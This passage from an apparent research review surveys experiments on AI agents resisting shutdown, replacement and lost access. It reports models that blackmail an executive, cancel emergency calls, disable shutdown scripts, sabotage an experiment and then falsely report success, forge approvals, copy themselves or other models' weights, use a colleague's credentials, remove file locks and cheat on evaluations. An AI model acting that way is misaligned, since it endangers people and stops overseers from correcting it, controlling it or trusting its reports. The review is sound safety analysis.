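Palisade's researchers didn't think unclear wording or a drive to survive could fully explain the behavior. According to Live Science, they thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. This training may teach some models to put finishing a task above following instructions carefully. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Gemini was trying to finish its task, so the two groups differ mainly over how much clear instructions would reduce the behavior.

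The Grok 4 results support Palisade on that point. The instruction to allow shutdown even at the expense of the task leaves little to misunderstand, and Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setup and found that they worked less well than the prompts they had written themselves. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they expect that resistance could return if the experiment were modified.

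One reader of their post objected that the original instruction had been clear enough. The reader argued that someone told to take a math quiz and to hand over their pen if asked wouldn't hide the pen. A team member replied that an escape room is a closer comparison. If a player has just spotted the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game, the player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

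Gemini's written reasoning is more consistent with treating the shutdown as an escape-room puzzle than as a quiz. This is not very reassuring, because an agent that mistakes a real disconnection for a puzzle will still try to get around it.

Another reader argued that Gemini still recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but that clearer instructions outweighed this reason for staying on. The reply distinguished a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which a model protects itself because shutdown would interrupt a task it was given, from a general tendency toward self-preservation built in by training. The experiment offers evidence only for the narrow version, which is less alarming because whoever sets the task can also tell the model what takes priority over it.

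A motive to finish the task is enough to cause trouble during disconnection, because an administrator who interrupts an agent leaves its task unfinished. But the remedy depends on where that motive comes from. If the agent persists only because of its instructions, better instructions should help.

A commenter on Palisade's interim report tested the idea that these models behave as if a hidden grader were going to score them. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that a model earned points for finishing the problems, but once it learned of an imminent shutdown, it earned points only if the shutdown took place. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When the commenter added the "never run again" warning, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice and the other two models never did. The commenter had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result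 for o3 is the most convincing.

This helps explain why the same warning had such a large effect in Palisade's tests. The warning of permanent shutdown seems to matter mainly when the instructions leave the model some room to choose. A weak preference for survival could produce that pattern, but so could a model acting out the role it thinks the scenario calls for. The best explanation is that the models were trying to finish the task, and that the wording determined how often they put this ahead of allowing the shutdown.

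Models may act on other motives in other settings. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, some models resisted replacement even when they had no assigned goal to protect. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports research in which models schemed to keep other models running. Neither self-preservation nor trying to finish a math quiz would explain that behavior.

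### Thorstad's reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and doesn't expect opponents of the larger worry to deny that future models will too unless developers intervene. But Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that Palisade's results are much evidence of whether a model would resist when its actions threatened an existential catastrophe.

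One limitation of these experiments is that nothing bad would have happened if the models had finished the math quiz. A model that carries on with a quiz might still stop if continuing would kill people. This is a good reason not to extrapolate to catastrophes, but it matters much less for an office agent, whose work is as ordinary as the quiz.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Later work partly addresses this concern, including Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a model controlled a robot dog with orders to patrol a room. When the model saw a person press a red shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it in simulation.

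The model in that experiment saw a notice that wasn't addressed to it, which is closer to an agent working out for itself that somebody is disconnecting it. However, Palisade had still designed the task around a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which the rate for resisting shutdown was roughly 16%, among the lowest of the motives it covered.

Thorstad adds that the problem lies largely with one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. That is fair compared with o3 and GPT-5, which almost always complied when the user's message told them to allow shutdown. But it understates how widespread resistance was, because codex-mini resisted 47% of the time and six models resisted at least once despite an instruction to allow shutdown.

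Thorstad's remaining reason is that clearer instructions removed the resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests. Thorstad adds that the resistance also disappeared when the models were told they had to shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had meant this message as a threat, to bring out any survival drive. Compliance was already at 100% without the message, so their test can't show that an explanation helps. It does show that an alarming notice need not provoke resistance when the instructions are clear.

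Operators can write such instructions for revoked credentials too, but they help only if the agent recognizes a revocation when it meets one.

### Stop requests to models of 2026

The models in Palisade's main study date from 2025 or earlier. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones with a method that can turn almost any recorded agent session into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and record what the model does next. They used 50 tasks each from two sets of software problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They tested each model with six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

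An agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a task has reason to check who wrote it, since attackers also plant instructions in the material that agents read. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a signature on the request before deciding whether to stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

When the signature check was available, non-compliance was low, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

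These rates cannot be compared with Palisade's because the tests measured different things. Biyani and colleagues recorded a single response and blocked any commands for the task, so no model had a chance to disable anything. Carrying on with the task is also much milder than sabotage.

Without the signature check, the results changed sharply for several models. The table gives these results for Terminal-Bench tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a stop request in files or query results that the agent read, and the agent was supposed to keep working.

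| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

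Fable 5 looks obedient in some columns and stubborn in others, but it may have consistently followed one policy of not stopping for text that anybody could have written. That policy has some merit. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

The same caution is a problem for disconnection. Revoking a token produces an unsigned error that doesn't ask the agent to stop. If a model keeps working after a plain request to stop because it can't tell who sent the request, an administrator has little reason to expect an error message to stop it.

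In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses continued the task without registering a refusal or a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of these responses.

Agents sometimes failed to comply even after verifying a shutdown request. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In one of the benchmark tests, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Kimi also received a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and an order to stop at once. It responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Kimi took the notice as a reason to hurry, which is a mild form of the reaction that people who worry about partial revocation have in mind.

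Biyani and colleagues had a second model label the reasons that agents gave for not complying. On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The most common reason was doubt about the request on Terminal-Bench (39%) and putting the task first on SWE-chat (26%). Stated reasons can mislead, as Palisade's models showed, but comparing agents' responses to different requests provides some independent evidence. In the main tests, rates of non-compliance were lowest in all three settings after a message that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. That message did not order the agent to stop, but it removed the reason to continue, which should reduce non-compliance if agents persist mainly to finish the task.

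These results might reflect how models behave when they suspect a test. Two other models judged how much each transcript looked like an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request appeared. SWE-chat scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to deployed agents, at least for coding work.

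### When the notice comes

Two of these studies varied the timing of a shutdown request. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found full compliance when the order came after the task. Biyani and colleagues placed their requests throughout unfinished tasks and found no point that was reliably the best time to interrupt. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end (1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek), as more agents explained that they were nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it treated late requests as less suspicious. SWE-chat showed no clear trend.

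No published experiment appears to compare models that receive notice of a shutdown with models that don't. For a complete shutdown, the result of such a comparison is nearly obvious, since a model with no sign of the shutdown has nothing to react to. All the resistance in these experiments occurred after the experimenters had given the model notice and while they left its tools working.

The comparison would be far more informative for partial revocation, where an agent keeps some of its access. If email agents searched for passwords more often after reading that they would lose their cloud files next than after seeing only an error, operators should either not announce a staged disconnection or remove all access at once. If the agents searched less often, operators should tell them what is happening.

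Existing results give some support to both compliance and resistance. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests, models complied 100% of the time when given clear instructions, and in Santos-Grueiro's, two of the models made almost no unauthorized changes when notified that approval had been withdrawn. But Kimi worked faster when it learned that it had little time left, and the robot's model interfered after seeing someone press the button.

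A case inside OpenAI, which was not a staged experiment, shows how an agent may respond to advance notice of a shutdown. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for an access key it lacked. Once it had the key, it changed its own configuration and moved itself to the new environment.

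Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment, but thought other incidents could be worse if a model prepared for shutdown. The agent got the key through the researcher, so it did not circumvent anything. But it used the time between the notice and the shutdown to gain a new credential and keep itself running.

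## Experiments in which models could stop their own replacement

The models Palisade tested could avoid shutdown by disabling a script. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, published in June 2025, models could instead pressure the person who had decided to replace them. The researchers tested sixteen models from several developers, each as the email agent of a fictional company. The agent could read company emails showing that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a new model and was having an affair.

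Salib (2025) explains in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that the agent could send emails and run commands, and that many versions of the experiment gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. In one run, a Claude model wrote to Kyle that "all relevant parties" would receive evidence of the affair unless he canceled the wipe planned for 5 p.m.

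In a more extreme scenario, a faulty lock traps Kyle in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the agent can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces Anthropic's results from 100 runs per model:

| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Canceled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
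| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Other models varied more in the emergency scenario. Claude Sonnet 3.6 canceled the call in 93% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22% and GPT-4.5 in 7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never canceled it. The researchers left out models that canceled more than 1% of calls when they had no reason to want Kyle dead, so careless use of the tool can't explain these rates.

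### Threat, conflict, both or neither

In the main scenarios, the agent faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the new model's goal. The researchers also tested each pressure without the other.

To test the effect of a goal conflict without the threat of replacement, the researchers had the company turn against the agent's goal. A supposed competitor then asked the agent for confidential plans, and the researchers made clear that the agent wouldn't be replaced for refusing. Salib reports that all sixteen models leaked documents in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%.

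To test the threat of replacement alone, researchers gave the agent no explicit goal and told it that a better model with the same aims would replace it. According to Salib, rates of harmful behavior stayed high. When told that its replacement would share its values, Claude Opus 4 reasoned in one run that this "cannot be verified".

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked information in one run out of a hundred.

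The result for the threat of replacement alone is the most surprising, because an agent that cares only about its goal has little reason to resist a successor that will pursue the same goal. Doubt about the successor could give it a reason, as it did for Opus 4. The models may also have had a tendency to resist replacement that didn't depend on a goal.

Later work suggests that these results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of this kind largely to prompts that stressed how important the assigned goal was. When they left out that language, which they noted companies almost never use in real prompts, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. Prompt wording can't fully explain Anthropic's results, because some of its models blackmailed Kyle without any explicit goal,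 but the DeepMind finding is a good reason to expect much lower rates in an ordinary office.

### An early warning and a working mailbox

The timing in Anthropic's study matters more for the question of disconnection than the exact rates do. All of the agent's tools still work when it learns from ordinary company email that it will be replaced, and it has until 5 p.m. to act.

Blackmail is a form of shutdown resistance that requires only the mailbox the firm gave the agent for its work and something damaging in the archive. A firm could therefore still be blackmailed after closing every technical route around disconnection, such as stolen passwords and gaps in the sandbox. But if the firm revoked the mailbox before the agent could learn of the planned shutdown, the agent couldn't use it to send the threat.

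The researchers never removed access during a run, so the study provides no evidence on whether an agent that had just lost its mailbox would look for another way to reach Kyle.

The researchers also deliberately left the agent few alternatives. Willison quotes them as saying that current systems "preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals when possible" and turned to harm once the researchers had closed those off. Salib expects that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't shown it failing. The high rates therefore apply to an agent that has run out of acceptable options. An administrator could avoid that situation by giving the agent someone it can raise objections with.

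### How newer models score

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a very large improvement over earlier Claude models. Anthropic added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in two of the roughly 52,000 prompts that Anthropic ran on each model. Earlier Claude models often recognized that blackmail was wrong but decided that their goal justified it. Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to treat such acts as unacceptable whatever the goal.

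In separate tests on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. When the model did resist, it often gave other reasons, such as security concerns or doubt that the replacement was legitimate. Biyani and colleagues later found similar doubts among models that received stop requests they couldn't verify.

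According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment test. Anthropic said of Haiku 4.5's result that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behavior in real situations of that kind, because the model often recognized the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of what went wrong and how it improved. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools, so it didn't cover an agent with a mailbox and a threat to its existence. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had picked up from its original training text. They don't think training had rewarded blackmail by accident.

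The researchers tried the most direct remedy, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

In the best dataset, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this text worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. Most of the effect came from the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave.

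Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A near-zero blackmail score is therefore weak evidence about how Sonnet 4.5 would respond to a revoked token. Opus 4.5's 0% score is better evidence because it wasn't trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn, however, that this score doesn't guarantee safe behavior elsewhere.

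Newer models may also misbehave in a different way. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, describes Mythos 5.1 as showing signs of misalignment "in pursuit of task completion", such as working around broken permission checks. Working around permission checks is closer to getting around a disconnection than blackmail is.

### Role-play and recognizing a test

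The main objection to these experiments is that the scenarios resemble fiction. An inbox that contains both a plan to replace the agent and proof of an affair makes blackmail an obvious move. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in the original study that they might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model was inclined to use every detail they supplied.

Kutasov and colleagues give this explanation more support. They think the model reads the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction about AI often goes. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

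A real threat would be harmful even if the model were role-playing, but role-play affects how far the results extend. If dramatic details trigger the behavior, a revoked token that produces a routine error should trigger it much less often than Kyle's emails did.

Another version of the objection is that the models know they are in a test and play along. If so, they should blackmail more often when they think the scenario is fake. Anthropic asked models to consider, before acting, whether they were in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it said the scenario was real than in runs where it said it was in a test, which counts against this explanation. The result doesn't prove that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect why it acted, and the runs could have differed in other ways.

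The result also raises the opposite worry, that models behave better in tests than in real use. Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests often enough to make this a serious possibility, so Anthropic tried to suppress that recognition. The researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity linked to recognizing tests, in one case by comparing its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then shifted the activity away from the "fictional" side while the model took the tests.

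| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misconduct normally | Misconduct with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later experiment raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Pushing the model's internal activity in ten random directions produced no misconduct, so the increase wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. The experiment came from research on a model's "global workspace", which *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes as a small set of internal representations that the model can report on and use in deliberate reasoning.

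Recognizing tests therefore explains some of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior, but probably not most of it. With recognition suppressed, its rate on the mixed temptations was still below Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%, and its 7% was far below Opus 4's 96% in the blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5's figures could be too low if the model still partly recognized the tests, or too high if the intervention also weakened its reasoning or ethical judgment. In one run, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any stated deliberation, which was unusual for misconduct on these tests.

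Newer models still pose the problem of recognizing tests. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), the independent evaluator METR warns that Opus 4.6's recognition of tests may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model, and notes some minor misconduct that the assessment missed. The evidence on resistance to shutdown is more reassuring for Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse when its recognition of tests was suppressed, but that the effects on self-preservation were limited.

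### Agents that met restrictions in simulations

The simulations by Lynch and colleagues resemble disconnection more closely, because some of the agents lost a permission or expected to lose one. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and adjusted them to particular models, so the results are better evidence that misconduct can happen than of how often it happens.

In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to a planned experiment. After its second objection, the project lead restricts its permission to post in the discussion channel and tells it that the decision is final. Gemini reads this history and looks for another way to intervene. It reasons that the team would restart the job if Gemini canceled it openly, so it plants a file of zeros where the training program will load it. This makes the experiment do nothing.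 Gemini then reports that everything ran successfully.

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one run, and the other ten models never did, though many intervened openly without authorization. In 12 runs, more than for any other model, Gemini's output included a remark that the scenario might be a test. Gemini concealed its interference in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspicion of a test affected its behavior.

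This case resembles a partial revocation, but Gemini used its remaining access to sabotage the experiment, not to regain its permission to post. It had objected before it lost the permission, and the researchers didn't run a version without the restriction. The simulation therefore can't show whether losing access made sabotage more likely.

In another simulation, the same model works as a security agent and learns that an upcoming review may restrict its autonomy. It deploys security procedures without authorization and forges a manager's name as the approver. When it learns that it could lose its write access for unauthorized deployments, it deletes files. The prospect of losing access seems to have prompted the agent to hide evidence while it still could.

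Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an assistant called Atlas, got around a restriction with a person's help. It believed that its company had published a misleading safety result, and it tried to email outside auditors after leadership had told it to drop the matter. The system blocked the email, and a channel shared with other companies didn't allow AI assistants to post. Atlas then gave a worried employee evidence, pointed out that a human could post in the channel, and helped write the message she posted. Atlas circumvented a standing restriction, but it hadn't lost access partway through the task.

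The researchers give no rate for this behavior because they had no reliable way to count it automatically. In the closest comparison, Opus 4.7 refused to share its observations with the employee because it had agreed to drop the matter. Cutting an agent's technical connections may not isolate it if people, such as this employee, can still talk to it and act for it.

In another case, Gemini received notice of its own shutdown. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use, with instructions to "comply gracefully" if its operator ordered a shutdown. The operator asked it to close its open code proposals, write a final post and send a summary of its work. Gemini first copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. When told to remove the backup, it took down the visible request and secretly made another copy. The operator had left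 Gemini's access in place so that it could wind down its work, and Gemini used that access to preserve itself. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this behavior either.

### Models that protect other models

When a firm disconnects one agent, others may still have working access. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models in that position would resist the other model's removal. They called this resistance "peer preservation".

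In their experiments, a model worked as an agent at a fictional AI company, either grading another model or managing the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In each scenario, doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the tasks in detail. In one, if the other model scored below a threshold, a settings file controlled whether the company would shut it down. In another, the agent could move only recent files off a server due for closure, and the other model's weights were too old to qualify. The agent also learned whether it had worked well with the other model in the past.

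Kahn reports that all seven models in the original study protected the other model at significant rates without being asked. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs when it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of runs, and once changed a file's date so that it met the rule for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

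The prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing the task, so the explanation Google DeepMind's researchers gave for earlier results doesn't apply here. The original researchers listed several other possible explanations, including role-play, imitation of training text and an overly broad idea of harm learned from safety training. They also ran the file scenarios in two programs that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too. Using these programs made the software more realistic, but the scenarios were still invented by the researchers.

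The replication retested five of the models and mostly confirmed that they protected partners more when they had worked well with them, but it couldn't confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

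In the replication, researchers also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. They found no significant difference in how much the models protected the employee and the other model. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely cause of the behavior, while an overly broad idea of harm fits the results well. Confusion doesn't explain the behavior either, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs where that model misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

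An operator who asks one agent to disconnect another is therefore relying on an agent that may resist the task. The presence of another agent may also affect how a model responds to its own removal. In the original study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when it was alone and in 31% on average when it knew of a second model. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, the other model would "lose its partner".

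## What agents do when a permission is denied or a connection fails

Most of the models that faced shutdown or replacement still had all their tools. An agent that has lost only its mailbox has a more ordinary problem, which is that it can't finish its task by the usual means. Agents have the same problem whenever a website denies them access or a file is locked, so researchers can test it without inventing a scenario about an executive with a secret. In most of these tests the obstacle was there from the start, so they show how agents persist on a blocked task. Only a few come close to showing how an agent reacts when someone takes away access it had.

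### A rejected credential and a locked file

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ran a test that closely resembles the email agent's situation. They took 100 recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent and cut each one off partway through. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each took over as the agent in all 100 sessions, while a second model wrote the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands.

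In one scenario, the user asks the agent to submit finished code to a shared project. The service rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in one to six of 100 runs, and DeepSeek did so most often. The rate among agents that found the credential must be higher, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it.

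In DeepSeek's worst run, the model reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky", switched anyway, and submitted the code under the colleague's name. The simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could withdraw the submission or should leave that to the user. DeepSeek used the colleague's account again to withdraw it. By then its reasoning described the user's own token as revoked, not just unavailable because of an outage.

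In another scenario, the agent has to edit a particular file, but its attempt fails because the file is read-only. The models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the highest rate, first treated the lock as a routine fault. It then recognized that the protection was deliberate, removed it, and continued for sixty more messages without telling the user.

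Part of the gap between the two scenarios comes from opportunity, since every agent that tried to edit the file ran into the lock. But ownership probably matters too. A locked file in the user's own project looks like something the user would want fixed, while a colleague's credential clearly belongs to someone else. If so, the email agent might hesitate to use an employee's password but not to issue itself a new token, which would look like a repair of its own access.

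A read-only error is also ambiguous, so Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file scenario with a rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek completely stopped getting around the lock, but Kimi still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to work around it. In a milder case, Kimi reflexively tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit.

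For two of the three models, then, the rate was very high only when nobody had said what the lock meant. Clear instructions similarly reduced shutdown resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests. A revoked token usually comes with no such explanation, so the version without the rule is the better guide to how an agent would respond to one.

These results are less open to the complaint that the models were playing along with a test. A judge model found the continued sessions about as realistic as the recordings they came from. In 900 runs, no model stated that it was in a test, and five voiced some doubt. However, the second model simulated the results of the agent's commands, so no real lock or account was involved. The second model and the judges also came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have skewed its scores.

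### Blocked networks and unwelcome visitors

Many agents keep retrying a blocked network connection. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under security settings of different strictness. Under a strict policy derived from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency, 675 of 2,051 trials ran into at least one block. Trials that hit a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while trials in which the agent lacked a system privilege averaged 1.4 privilege denials.

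The difference makes sense, because lost connections often come back but missing privileges are rarely restored. But the study counts every denied operation separately, so ten denials could mean one route tried ten times or several different routes. Half of the blocks also came from just five of the 88 tasks. Even an agent that only retries is still working on the problem while the administrator moves on to the next removal.

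*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes how web agents responded to similar checks meant to block bots on websites that the researchers had set up. Claude's Chrome agent refused 20 separate times to solve one such check. Skyvern, another agent, sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly and sometimes entered made-up credentials to try to get in. ChatGPT Agent sometimes moved on to related sites, apparently looking for a weaker one, but failed there too.

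The Claude agents cited safety guidelines against getting past human-verification checks, which suggests that training agents to respect a specific kind of barrier can work. They might still try to get around a barrier their training didn't cover.

Munirathinam found that some agents also stop when a notice tells them to, even if nothing enforces it. The agents were asked to check the free disk space on a server. Their credentials worked, but when they connected, they saw a notice telling AI agents not to proceed. Claude Code agents stopped even when told in their system prompt that the server's owner had authorized the check, because they gave the server's own policy more weight than the claim in the prompt.

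That is nearly the reverse of the locked-file result, where most agents removed or went around a real lock. Here the agents stopped even though nothing prevented them from continuing. The models differed, so the comparison is loose, but unlike the file error, the notice made clear that someone wanted the agent to leave.

### Tasks that no agent could finish

Removing an agent's access can make its task impossible. Several studies look at how models behave on impossible tasks, though the tasks were usually impossible from the start.

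*ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that a model could pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined newer models on hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model attempted to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models didn't do so more often. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

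The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. *ImpossibleBench* counts a model as cheating only if it passes, so it misses failed attempts by weaker models, whereas AISI counted attempts. More capable models could therefore cheat successfully more often without being more inclined to try. That would still be a problem for an operator who depends on the agent failing to find another route.

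A setup error made one of AISI's exercises impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the systems running the evaluation, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. No one had taken anything away from the model or threatened it, but a partial revocation can leave an agent in the same position, with a task it can't complete and enough access to look for help elsewhere.

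The research group METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating in capability evaluations for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* adds that there were probably more attempts that failed. Cheating on hard tasks is therefore not an isolated event, but the count alone doesn't show how often it happens.

### How often agents stop and say so

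When an agent is denied a permission, the best response for its operator is usually to stop and report that it could not go on. Few studies directly measure how often agents do this. In Lim and Neo's locked-file scenario without the rule, agents got around the lock in all but 6 to 13 of 100 runs, so they can have stopped and reported in at most that many. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek never got around the lock, but in some runs they may have found a permitted route instead of stopping. In Santos-Grueiro's study, nearly all the agents that a live service turned away used a permitted fallback instead of stopping.

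Asking an agent afterward is not a reliable way to find out what it did. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought it was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

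The same applies to an agent that has regained access to its mailbox. If it treats the new token as a repair, it may report that it sent the mail without mentioning that it used a new token to do so.

### What developers have seen in use

Developers can observe their agents on real tasks, where nobody designed the obstacle. According to OpenAI's system card (safety report) for the GPT-5.6 models, they were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Lim and Neo cite an example from the card in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job, which the user had not authorized.

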